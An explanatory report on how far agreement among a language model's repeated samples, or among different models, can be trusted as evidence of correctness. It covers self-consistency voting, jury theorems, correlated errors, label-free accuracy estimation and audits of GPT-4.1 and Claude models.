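# Agreement across model size and thinking time as evidence that an AI's answer is correct

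## What does it mean for an answer to stay stable, and why would anyone rely on it?

An AI model's answer is stable if it stays the same when someone changes the random sample, the length of the reasoning, the size of the model, or the model family. Measuring stability requires only some extra runs and a way to tell whether two answers match. Because it doesn't require an answer key, researchers and companies use stability as a rough sign of correctness when they cannot check the answer itself. However, a model can also return the same wrong answer every time.

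This report concerns large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The value of a repeated answer as evidence depends a good deal on how these models produce text.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. For example, *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, uses the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words, where "all" gets a probability of .44, "the" .33, "your" .15 and "that" .08. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the next token. Two complete runs on the same question, called samples, can therefore differ from an early token onward and end in different answers.

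A setting called temperature controls how much the draw can vary. The model first computes a raw score $u_i$ for each token, and the temperature $\tau$ divides the scores before they become probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

In the four-word example, "all" has a probability of .44 at a temperature of 1, .59 at 0.5 and .95 at 0.1. At a temperature of 10, the four words are almost equally likely. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and so produces identical text on every run. Agreement between samples thus depends partly on the temperature the user sets. Twenty matching answers at temperature 1 are better evidence of stability than twenty at temperature zero, which could not have differed.

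A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical values inside the network that training adjusts. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Developers often release a family of models in several sizes, and Jurafsky and Martin put the range at under a billion to many trillions of parameters. Performance depends mainly on the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the computation used for training. "Scale" usually means a model's size together with its training computation.

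Inference compute is the computation a model uses to answer questions after training, and there are two ways to use more of it. A parallel method generates several separate answers and keeps one. A sequential method extends a single attempt, so the model reasons for longer or criticizes its first answer and revises it. Developers can get longer reasoning by rewarding it in training. *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a cruder method, which is to append the word "wait" so that the model continues.

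Researchers disagree about whether sequential refinement or parallel sampling makes better use of compute. Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, gave five open models the same token budget on three reasoning benchmarks, and sequential refinement beat parallel voting in 95.6% of the configurations. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) gives one reason to expect such a result: on problems that a model is unlikely to solve in any one attempt, each additional success can require exponentially more samples, so parallel methods level off. The difference also matters for stability. Parallel samples are generated separately, while a model revising its answer has the earlier one in front of it, so an answer that survives revision is a different kind of evidence from one that appears in two separate runs.

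### Why anyone needs a signal without an answer key

Training and supervising an AI both require some way to tell whether its answers are right. In parts of mathematics and programming, a computer can check them. Developers use these checks in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a stage of training that rewards the model for each response an automatic check finds correct. This method only works where answers can be checked automatically.

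People can fill some of the gap, but less as the work gets harder. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) raises the concern that people may lose the ability to verify AI outputs efficiently as tasks grow more complex. The resulting problem of how to give accurate training supervision to increasingly powerful models is called scalable oversight.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success, while fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies, do not. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. The troublesome fuzzy tasks are those that human reviewers systematically misjudge. Their approval is then weak evidence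 that an answer is correct, and a model trained on that approval learns to produce errors that reviewers miss.

Even when a task has clear right and wrong answers, AI can produce answers faster than people can check them. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 mathematics problems, then withdrew three of them for errors within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI had translated the main results of about 42% of the manuscripts into Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof, according to reporting by The Verge summarized in Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). People had to check the rest, which mathematicians expected to take years.

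Long tasks are also hard to check. An AI agent, meaning a model that acts by calling other programs, may take hundreds of steps before it delivers anything. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing the final output does not reliably catch an agent's mistakes, and that nobody can list every possible sequence of actions to test beforehand. Forecasts can eventually be checked, but only after the decision they were supposed to inform.

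Hence the appeal of a label-free signal, a measure of likely correctness that needs no answer key. Agreement is the simplest one available.

### Four kinds of stability

An invented question shows why it matters which thing someone varies. A reservoir gains a fifth of its water in spring, then loses a fifth of what it holds in summer. How does it end up, compared with the start? The correct answer is 4% lower, since 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. The tempting answer is "the same". Suppose that a small model, tested four ways, gives these results:

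| Stability across | What changes | What stays fixed | Invented result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | The random draw | Model, question, settings | "The same" in 19 of 20 samples: stable |
| Reasoning lengths | How long the model reasons | Model and question | "The same" after brief reasoning, "4% lower" after long reasoning: unstable |
| Sizes in one family | The number of parameters | Developer and, roughly, training method | The small model gives "the same", the large one "4% lower": unstable |
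| Model families | The developer and its training data | Question and rough size | Another company's small model also gives "the same": stable |

Someone who only resampled the small model would see 95% agreement and accept a wrong answer. Checking with the other company's small model would reassure them again. A single run with longer reasoning would have given them reason to doubt the answer.

They could not have known from that longer run alone which answer to keep. A changed answer shows only that at least one of the two is wrong. Without an answer key, people still need a reason to prefer the longer chain of reasoning or the larger model. That preference is natural, but it is an assumption they have to test separately.

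The comparisons are also less clean than they look in the table. Developers often train a smaller model for longer to make up for its size, so two models in the same family may differ in more than parameter count. Models from different companies have usually learned from much of the same public text, so a shared error may come from that text rather than from two separate attempts at the problem.

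### Self-consistency, the original method

Most work on agreement between samples goes back to *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, by Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google (2022). They used chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt contains worked examples so that the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The usual practice was to decode greedily and take the resulting answer. They instead drew 40 samples at a moderate temperature, discarded the reasoning, and took the most common final answer.

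One of their examples asks for the distance between a cyclist's two stops on a 60-mile trip, where the first stop is after 20 miles and the second is 15 miles before the end. With greedy decoding, the model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. One sample subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Both samples reached the correct answer, 25.

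The intuition, which they compare to everyday human experience, is that confidence should rise when "multiple different ways of thinking lead to the same answer". It rests on the hypothesis that correct reasoning converges on one answer, while faulty reasoning scatters. This is plausible for the cyclist, where a slip could occur at any step and lead anywhere. It fails for the reservoir, where one mistake is more tempting than the correct calculation, and a majority vote of 19 to 1 discards the only right answer. How strongly agreement supports an answer therefore depends on how likely the samples are to go wrong together.

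On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the vote raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 56.5% to 74.4%. Models have improved since then. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 95% of 60 competition problems, which are far harder than GSM8K, while answering each only once. Voting still compares well with more expensive ways of choosing an answer. In the same paper, a majority vote on 292 sets of three candidate answers from cheaper models gave 182 correct answers. Having the same model read all three and pick one gave 186, but the vote cost 12–21% less.

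Another finding from 2022 has had a longer life. Wang and colleagues noticed that the share of samples agreeing with the winning answer rose and fell with accuracy, and they proposed using it as an estimate of the model's uncertainty. If $K$ samples include $n_{\text{maj}}$ copies of the most common answer, the share is

$$C = \frac{n_{\text{maj}}}{K}$$

The name "self-consistency" now covers both the voting procedure and this number. The number seems to contain information that the model's token probabilities did not. When Wang and colleagues weighted each vote by the model's length-adjusted probability for that solution, accuracy on GSM8K was 74.1%, no better than with a plain count, because the model assigned about the same probability to its right and wrong solutions.

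*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) describes how engineers have since used $C$ to decide when to pass a question to a more expensive model, how many more samples to draw, and when a system should decline to answer. These uses rest on a stronger assumption than the vote did. The vote is worthwhile as long as the most common answer is right more often than a single attempt. Using $C$ as a confidence score assumes that an answer with 95% agreement is more likely to be right than one with 60%, and audits of that assumption have found the link between agreement and correctness real but often weak.

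The original method applies only where answers come from a fixed set, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, which limits its use in the hard cases above. For a proof or a research plan, someone must first decide what counts as agreement between two outputs.

Studies of such signals often use two measures, AUROC and calibration. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) uses AUROC to score how well one model's disagreement with another identifies errors. Calibration is how closely stated or implied confidence matches the actual rate of being right. For example, when 80% of samples agree, a calibrated model is right 80% of the time.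 A signal can have a high AUROC and still be poorly calibrated. If agreement were 99% on every correct answer and 95% on every wrong one, AUROC would be 1, but anyone who read the 95% as the probability of being right would be badly misled.

### Stable and wrong

Setting stability against correctness gives four cases.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable** | Agreement supports a correct answer | A stable error: agreement gives no warning |
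| **Changing** | Agreement undersells a correct answer | Disagreement flags the error |

Without an answer key, an observer can tell whether an answer is stable but not whether it is correct. A model may repeat an answer because it has worked the problem out or, as Ding notes, because every sample relies on the same memorized shortcut or misconception. The value of stability as evidence therefore depends on how common stable but wrong answers are, and whether they become more common as models improve.

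"Grows" can mean more than one thing here, as some invented numbers show. Suppose an older model gets 60 of 100 questions right, 50 of them stably, and 10 of its 40 errors are stable. A newer model gets 90 right, 88 of them stably, and 8 of its 10 errors are stable. The cell of stable errors has shrunk from 10 to 8. A stable answer is also safer to accept, since 8 of 96 are wrong, compared with 10 of 60 before. But the share of errors that are stable has risen from a quarter to four fifths, so disagreement now flags only 2 of the 10 errors. The 8 in 96 matters to someone deciding whether to accept a stable answer, and the 8 in 10 to someone searching for the newer model's remaining errors.

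## When does agreement count as evidence of truth?

If two models give the same answer, they are either both right or both wrong in the same way. Their agreement supports the answer only to the extent that they are more likely to match on a right answer than on a wrong one. That difference depends on how accurate the models are and how often they make the same mistakes.

### Two models, one answer

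Suppose that one model is right with probability $a$ and another with probability $b$, and that the success of one makes no difference to the chances of the other. Both are right with probability $ab$, and both are wrong with probability $(1-a)(1-b)$. Two wrong models can still disagree, so let $c$ be the share of their joint failures in which they give the same wrong answer. The chance that an agreed answer is right is then

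$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{ab}{ab + (1-a)(1-b)\,c}$$

| Accuracy of the two models | Wrong answers coincide | Both right | Same wrong answer | Agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 60% | 1 time in 3 | 42% | 4% | 91% |
| 70% and 60% | 9 times in 10 | 42% | 10.8% | 80% |
| 30% and 20% | 1 time in 3 | 6% | 18.7% | 24% |
| 30% and 20% | 9 times in 10 | 6% | 50.4% | 11% |

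Agreement makes an answer to the easier questions more likely to be right, even when the models' wrong answers nearly always match, but it makes an answer to the hard questions less likely to be right. On the hard questions, the stronger model is right 30% of the time overall, but only 24% of the time when the weaker model agrees, and 11% if their wrong answers usually match.

Writing the same calculation as odds shows where agreement stops helping. The odds that the first model's answer is right start at $a/(1-a)$, and agreement multiplies them by

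$$\frac{b}{(1-b)\,c}$$

Agreement therefore raises confidence only if this factor is above 1. If wrong answers coincide one time in three, the confirming model has to be right more than 25% of the time, and if they coincide nine times in ten, more than 47%. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so $c$ is 1 and the confirming model has to be right more than 50% of the time.

An average over the easier and the hard questions can hide the problem. In an equal mix of the two, if two wrong answers match one time in three, 68% of agreed answers are right. Someone who applied that 68% to a hard question would be almost three times too confident. The models' successes are also no longer independent across the mix, because both tend to fail on the same hard questions.

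### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known mathematical argument for trusting agreement is about people. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, considered a group that chooses between two options by majority vote, where one option is correct. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets it out, the theorem has two conditions:

- **Independence:** whether one voter is right makes no difference to the probability that any other voter is right.
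- **Competence:** every voter has the same probability of being right, and it is above one half.

Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group and approaches 1 (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties). By the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes settles near each voter's probability of being right, so the correct side eventually gets a majority if that probability is even slightly above one half.

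List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, calculated how quickly a majority becomes more reliable as voters are added. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 75% of the time with 11 voters, 93% with 51 and 98% with 101. If each voter is right only 51% of the time, the majority is right just 74% of the time even with 1,001 voters. Condorcet's jury theorem also implies that if each voter is wrong more often than right, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

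Unanimity among such voters would be very strong evidence. When each is right 60% of the time and the two options start out equally likely, every vote for an option multiplies its odds by 1.5, so twenty matching votes bring them to more than 3,000 to 1. This calculation doesn't apply to twenty matching samples from a language model, because they all come from the same parameters, training data and prompt.

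Jurors have a milder version of the problem. A secret ballot stops them from influencing each other's votes, but they have all heard the same witnesses, and a convincing liar can mislead the whole jury. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such shared influences common causes. They make voters more likely to be right or wrong together, which breaks the independence condition.

One way to restore independence is to hold the common causes of the votes fixed. Given exactly what the witnesses said, one juror's vote no longer carries information about another's. But the competence condition must then hold for every set of facts, including those in which a witness lied and most jurors may well be wrong. Philosophers and economists who study jury theorems therefore face a dilemma, because holding enough facts fixed to make independence plausible makes competence implausible.

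Repeated sampling is an unusually clear case of this dilemma. Once the model, the question and the settings are fixed, separate samples are independent draws from one distribution, but the model may lack competence on that question. In the reservoir example, it gives the right answer in about one sample in twenty, and drawing more samples only confirms that rate.

A later theorem by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, allows for such cases. It requires only that voters' competence exceed one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. Larger majorities are still more reliable, but their reliability approaches a ceiling equal to the probability that the facts favor the truth plus half the probability that they favor neither side.

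Suppose that 90% of yes-or-no questions are straightforward for a model, so that each sample is right 90% of the time. The other 10% are misleading, and each sample is right only 10% of the time. A single sample is then right on 82% of all questions. A majority vote of three samples is right on 88%, and adding more samples never raises this above 90%. Even when twenty samples all agree, they are wrong one time in ten, because they are as likely to all agree on a misleading question as on a straightforward one.

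### Voting finds the most common answer

Most questions put to a language model have more than two possible answers. List and Goodin proved that Condorcet's result also holds for these questions when the option with the most votes wins, even without a majority. Each voter only has to be more likely to choose the correct option than any single wrong one, even if they are right less than half the time. A model that gives the right answer in 30% of samples can reliably reach it by a vote across samples, as long as no wrong answer reaches 30%.

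Voting converges on the model's most common answer, whether or not that answer is correct. List and Goodin worked through a case with three options, which each voter chooses with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. The 40% option wins outright 41% of the time with 11 voters, 61% with 51 and 97% with 1,001. If the voters are samples from a model and the 40% option is correct, replacing a single sample with a vote among 1,001 raises accuracy from 40% to 97%. If the 35% option is correct, the same change lowers accuracy from 35% to less than 4%.

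Statisticians describe the difference in terms of variance and bias. Variance is the random scatter of estimates around their average, and bias is the distance between that average and the truth. For the average of $n$ independent samples with bias $B$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected squared error is

$$B^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Suppose a dam is 100 meters high, and a model's estimates average 110 meters with a standard deviation of 20. The typical (root-mean-square) error is about 22 meters for one estimate and 10.2 for the average of a hundred. Averaging more samples reduces the random error toward zero, but the 10-meter bias remains, so the typical error never falls below 10 meters. Voting among distinct answers works in much the same way. Extra samples make the vote more likely to pick the model's most likely answer, but they don't make that answer more likely to be correct.

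Raising the temperature does not solve this, because it makes the samples more varied without necessarily changing the most common answer. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, drew 25 samples per question from each of five open models at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. The most common answer differed between the two temperatures in only 2.9% of cases. On yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, accuracy was 5.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The benchmark's creators had screened out questions that leading models could answer, so misleading questions are probably much more common there than in ordinary use. Still, the result shows that Condorcet's competence condition can fail badly on real questions.

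### How often two models accept the same false claim

Companies often have one model check another's output, or two models judge the same claim. The danger is that both accept a false claim, because then nothing alerts a person to the error. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) derives a formula for how often this happens and applies it to 15 open models.

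Consider only false claims. Let $E_1$ equal 1 when the first model wrongly accepts a claim and 0 otherwise, and define $E_2$ in the same way for the second model. Their averages, $p_1$ and $p_2$, are the two error rates. The product $E_1E_2$ equals 1 only when both models accept the claim, so its average is the joint error rate. By definition, the covariance of $E_1$ and $E_2$ is this joint rate minus $p_1p_2$. It also equals the correlation $\rho$ times the two standard deviations, which are $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for a quantity that is either 0 or 1. Hence

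$$P(\text{both accept}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. The error rates also set limits on the total:

$$\max(0,\; p_1+p_2-1) \;\le\; P(\text{both accept}) \;\le\; \min(p_1, p_2)$$

The upper limit applies when the less accurate model makes every mistake that the more accurate one makes. The lower limit is above zero only when the error rates add up to more than 100%. If one model accepts 60% of false claims and another accepts 70%, their errors must overlap on at least 30% of those claims.

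If one model accepts 10% of false claims, another accepts 5%, and their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. This rises to 5%, ten times as often, if the less accurate model accepts every false claim that the better one does, even though each model's accuracy is unchanged. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors gives about 2.5%. The less accurate model then rejects only about half of the false claims that the better one accepts, compared with 90% if their errors were independent.

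A good checker needs to be accurate, as well as having errors that are weakly correlated with the first model's. Suppose the first model accepts 10% of false claims. If the checker has a 5% error rate and the correlation is 0.3, both models accept 2.5% of false claims, as just calculated. If the checker is fully independent but has a 30% error rate, both accept 3%.

These rates are shares of the false claims, so the risk in trusting an accepted claim also depends on how many claims are false. Suppose 900 of 1,000 research hypotheses are false, and both models accept 90 of the 100 true ones. If their error rates are 10% and 5% and their errors are independent, they also both accept about 4.5 false hypotheses, so roughly 5% of the hypotheses they both accept are false. At the upper limit, they both accept 45 false hypotheses, and that share rises to 33%.

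### Estimating accuracy from agreement

All these calculations need error rates, and measuring those normally requires an answer key, but statisticians have found ways to estimate them from agreement alone. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied patient records in which the observers make mistakes and the true entry is unknown. Their method starts with a guess at the true entries and uses it to estimate each observer's error rate. It then revises the guess, giving more weight to observers who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. The standard version of this model assumes that observers' mistakes are independent of each other, given the true entry.

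With three yes-or-no classifiers (programs that sort items into two groups), the same assumption gives an exact solution. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, begin from the fact that two classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are their error rates and $e_{12}$ is the rate at which they err together, the agreement rate is

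$$a_{12} = 1 - e_1 - e_2 + 2e_{12}$$

If errors are independent, $e_{12}$ equals $e_1e_2$, and the equation rearranges to

$$2a_{12}-1 = (1-2e_1)(1-2e_2)$$

Three classifiers form three pairs, which give three equations for three unknown error rates. The solution for the first classifier is

$$1-2e_1 = \pm\sqrt{\frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}}$$

Suppose the three pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of items. The square root is then 0.8, so the first classifier's error rate is 10%. The negative root gives 90%, which fits the agreement rates equally well, because replacing every error rate $e$ with $1-e$ leaves them unchanged. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell remove the ambiguity by assuming every classifier does better than chance. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, use a similar product structure for larger groups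 of classifiers.

Shared errors can make such estimates much too low. If three classifiers all fail on the same 20% of items and err independently on 10% of the rest, each has a true error rate of 28%. Any two agree on 85.6% of items, from which the formula gives an error rate of about 8%, because it in effect counts the shared errors as correct answers.

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell proposed a way to relax the independence assumption, which they knew was unrealistic. Without it, $N$ classifiers give $N$ more unknown error rates than equations, so infinitely many solutions fit the data. Their method picks the solution with the least dependence between errors. They tested it on four classifiers that judged whether a noun phrase belonged to a category such as "city" or "river". The estimated error rates were off by 0.49 percentage points on average, compared with 2.82 for the exact formula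 applied to three of the classifiers. On brain-scan data, the estimates were off by an average of about 4 points with eight classifiers and 11 with four.

The noun-phrase result is impressive, but those classifiers used deliberately different evidence, such as spelling or nearby verbs. Choosing the least dependent solution is reasonable when the evidence differs like this. For the three classifiers with a shared 20% of failures, the same choice would favor an error rate near 8% over the true 28%.

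### Disagreement as an estimate of error

Another method needs only two neural networks. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, trained pairs of image classifiers with the same design on the same data, changing only random choices such as the order of the training examples. They counted how often the two networks disagreed on new, unlabeled images. If each network has an error rate of $\varepsilon$, the disagreement rate could be anywhere from 0, when the errors are identical, to $2\varepsilon$, when they never overlap. In practice it was close to $\varepsilon$, with the true error mostly between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate.

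For yes-or-no questions, this equality holds only if exactly half of each network's errors are shared. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) includes an example in which two classifiers each get two of four items wrong and share one error. They agree on two items, so their agreement rate and their accuracy are both 50%. But both are wrong on one of the two items where they agree, so the agreement rate can match accuracy for the whole set without showing which agreed answers to trust.

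Jiang and colleagues proved that disagreement equals error on average when the networks, taken as a group, are calibrated. Suppose 80% of networks trained this way answer A to certain questions, and 20% answer B. Two randomly chosen networks agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If the group is calibrated, A is correct on 80% of those questions and B on 20%, so a randomly chosen network is also right with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and the rates of disagreement and error are both 0.32.

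In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) objected that this reasoning is circular. Calibration can differ from one set of questions to another, and checking it on a new set requires the labels that the method was supposed to replace. They also found that groups of networks become less calibrated as their members disagree more, so the estimate is least reliable where errors are likely. In one of their examples, a model gives one answer 80% of the time, but that answer is correct only 30% of the time. The accuracy estimated from agreement would be 68%, but the true accuracy is 38%. The gap is larger for the reservoir question, where two samples match about 90% of the time and each is right 5% of the time.

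### A unanimous truth and a unanimous mistake

These failures all occur because the models' answers alone don't determine how many of them are correct. Suppose two models answer 100 yes-or-no questions and agree on 80 of them. They could be right on 75 of those 80 under one possible answer key and on 30 under another. The models' answers are the same in both cases, so a formula that uses only those answers must return the same estimate. More samples, more models or a cleverer vote would not fix this, because the answers would still be compatible with different keys. Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that the data fit several explanations equally well and more data of the same kind would not narrow them down.

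*The persuasiveness of democratic majorities* (Goodin and Estlund, 2004) describes the same problem in elections. If 60% of a large electorate votes for one of two options, and voters are independent and equally competent, then each voter had either about a 60% or about a 40% chance of being right, and we can't tell which from the vote count. A charitable observer might find a lopsided result more persuasive, because it is easier to believe that voters are right 70% of the time than 30%.

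Goodin and Estlund warn, however, that a vote can be nearly unanimous because the voters share a biased source. The US Senate passed the Gulf of Tonkin resolution, which authorized military force in Vietnam, by 88 votes to 2, a majority of about 98%. They find it equally incredible that senators were 98% likely or only 2% likely to be right on such a matter. They think the best explanation is that the senators all relied on President Johnson's fabrications. Twenty identical samples from a language model raise the same suspicion, because they all come from the same model.

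Models can agree even when there is no correct answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed different models strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Several pairs of models chose the same letter more often than chance would predict. The researchers also conclude that when models' errors are correlated, no rule using only the models' own signals, including their stated confidence, can reliably distinguish a unanimous right answer from a unanimous wrong one.

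Choosing between the possible answer keys requires information besides the answers. Often this comes from a labeled sample, where someone measures how often agreed answers are right on questions with known answers, then assumes that the new questions are similar. That assumption is weakest for questions too hard for anyone to check, which are also the questions where people most want a substitute for an answer key.

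Logical constraints can also rule out some answer keys. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in a later paper also titled *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, add constraints between categories, such as the rule that an item can belong to only one of them. If one classifier labels a phrase a city and another labels it a vegetable, at least one must be wrong. On four data sets, this brought the estimates within a few percent of the true accuracy. But wrong answers that are consistent with each other don't break these rules.

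## How well does agreement among repeated samples predict correctness?

Researchers measure this by counting how often a model is right at each level of agreement, which requires questions with known answers. In Ding's study, 53 students on a graduate computer science course collected 265,000 samples from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (nano, mini and full size), taking 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1. They used two benchmarks with very different answer formats. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, while AIME, an American mathematics competition, asks for a whole number from 0 to 999.

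Agreement and correctness rose together for every model and prompt, but not closely. Their rank correlation, which would be 0 if they were unrelated, ranged from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME. These figures slightly understate the relationship because an answer is either right or wrong. If half of the answers are right, even a signal that ranks every right answer above every wrong one has a rank correlation of only about 0.87. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same data in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* and found AUROCs from 0.61, not much better than guessing, to 0.85, which is fairly informative.

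### How often high agreement was wrong

Users mostly want to know how far to trust an answer that nearly all samples share. The table gives Ding's results on GPQA, where an entry means one student's 50 samples on one question.

| Model | Entries with at least 80% agreement | Wrong, all entries | Wrong, entries with at least 80% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 48% | 36% |
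| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 52% | 48% |

Full-size GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the entries where its samples agreed strongly, hardly better than its overall error rate of 52%. The table implies an error rate of about 65% on the remaining entries. On the same questions, the mini model was wrong on 36% of the entries with strong agreement and 68% of the rest, a gap about twice as wide. The larger model's samples agreed more, at 89% on average compared with 82%, but it was no more accurate. Ding suggests that the training a model gets after it first learns from text may concentrate its probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but did not test this explanation.

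A smaller check on Anthropic's Claude models, with 10 samples on each of 48 GPQA questions, gave a similar result. Opus 4.7 had the highest average agreement, 94%, but the answers on which its samples strongly agreed were wrong 36% of the time, compared with 20% for the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6. Two model families are too few to show that size itself is responsible.

Some of the agreement reflected the order of the options rather than knowledge of science. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the mini model chose the same content on only 35% of them, and the full-size model on 56%. Both models picked option D about 15% of the time, whatever it contained, although it should have been right 25% of the time. A model with such a bias repeats it in all 50 samples, and the resulting agreement looks like confidence. Accuracy also fell after shuffling, from 50% to 29% for the mini model and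 from 46% to 39% for the full-size one, but 48 questions are too few to measure these drops precisely.

Many of the errors persisted when the prompt changed. Each student wrote their own prompts, yet on 28% of the GPQA questions, every student who tested full-size GPT-4.1 got a wrong answer with at least 80% agreement. A few of these may be mistakes in the benchmark. On one question, the models consistently gave the same answer, which differed from the official one.

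The students in the audit may have shared code, and nobody recorded which version of each model they used, so Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with known versions from April 2025. Average agreement was again 89% for the full-size model and 82% for the mini, and both were right 48% of the time. The rank correlations were 0.35 and 0.41, too close to distinguish with so few questions. The finding that GPT-4.1's answers agree more often without being more accurate therefore seems solid, but the finding that their agreement is less informative is less certain. The main audit also included no models trained to reason at length, so the 48% may not apply to current systems.

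### Voting can raise the average and still hurt most questions

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) compared the chance that a single sample is right with the chance that a vote among 64 samples is right for each GPQA Diamond question. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B, two small open models. Yet it raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

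Both can be true because voting pushes the accuracy on each question toward 0 or 100%. Suppose a model answers ten questions. On six of them, 20% of its samples are right and a wrong answer is more common. On the other four, 60% of its samples are right. A single sample is right 36% of the time on average. With enough samples, a vote gets the first six questions wrong and the other four right. Average accuracy rises to 40%, even though voting hurts on most questions, because it loses 20 points on each of the six and gains 40 on each of the four.

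Bahuguna's percentages are thus less alarming than they sound. Any model whose most common answer is usually wrong will lose accuracy on most questions when it votes, because voting discards its occasional right answers. Qwen's vote was wrong on about 63% of questions, so a loss of accuracy on about 57% is unsurprising. Someone who can't tell whether voting will help or hurt on a single question still has slightly better odds with a vote. But extra samples don't make every answer safer. On the worst question, voting lowered Qwen's accuracy by 47 percentage points.

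Accuracy would be much higher if someone could tell in advance which questions to vote on. Bahuguna used the answer key to pick the best number of samples for each question, which brought Qwen to 48.6% and Llama to 44.0%. These ceilings are a few points too high, because the number was chosen and scored on the same samples. Bahuguna then tested a rule that didn't use the key. It took eight samples, accepted their most common answer if at least 75% agreed, and otherwise held a vote among 64. The rule needed about a third fewer samples than always using 64, and its accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points. It had little chance of doing better, since an answer that six out of eight samples share will usually win among 64 as well. Raising accuracy would require knowing when to reject the most common answer, and high agreement is only a reason to accept it.

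Agreement predicted correctness somewhat for Qwen. Its most common answer was right 52.5% of the time when at least 75% of samples agreed, compared with 27.7% when between half and 75% did. For Llama, the figures were 28.6% and 33.3%. Llama's single answers were barely more accurate than the 25% expected from guessing, and when a model is close to guessing, agreement among its samples is little evidence that the answer is correct.

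### What a wrong majority consists of

Suppose 45 out of 50 samples give the same wrong answer. The model may simply have a 90% chance of giving that answer each time. Or something particular to this set of samples, such as the wording of the prompt, may have pushed them toward that answer. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much of the agreement on wrong answers the first explanation accounts for.

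For each question in Ding's data, they used the other sets of samples to estimate how often the model gives each answer. They then simulated independent draws with those frequencies and kept the simulated sets in which a wrong answer won. Their measure compares the average agreement in these sets with that in the real sets where a wrong answer won:

$$\phi = \frac{\text{average agreement in simulated wrong majorities}}{\text{average agreement in real wrong majorities}}$$

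For the GPT-4.1 models, $\phi$ was between 0.81 and 0.93 on GPQA and between 0.59 and 0.78 on AIME. When the simulation spread wrong votes evenly over the wrong answers instead, it reproduced only 34–55% of the agreement. Therefore, when the majority answer to a multiple-choice question is wrong, it is usually because the model repeatedly picked one attractive wrong option.

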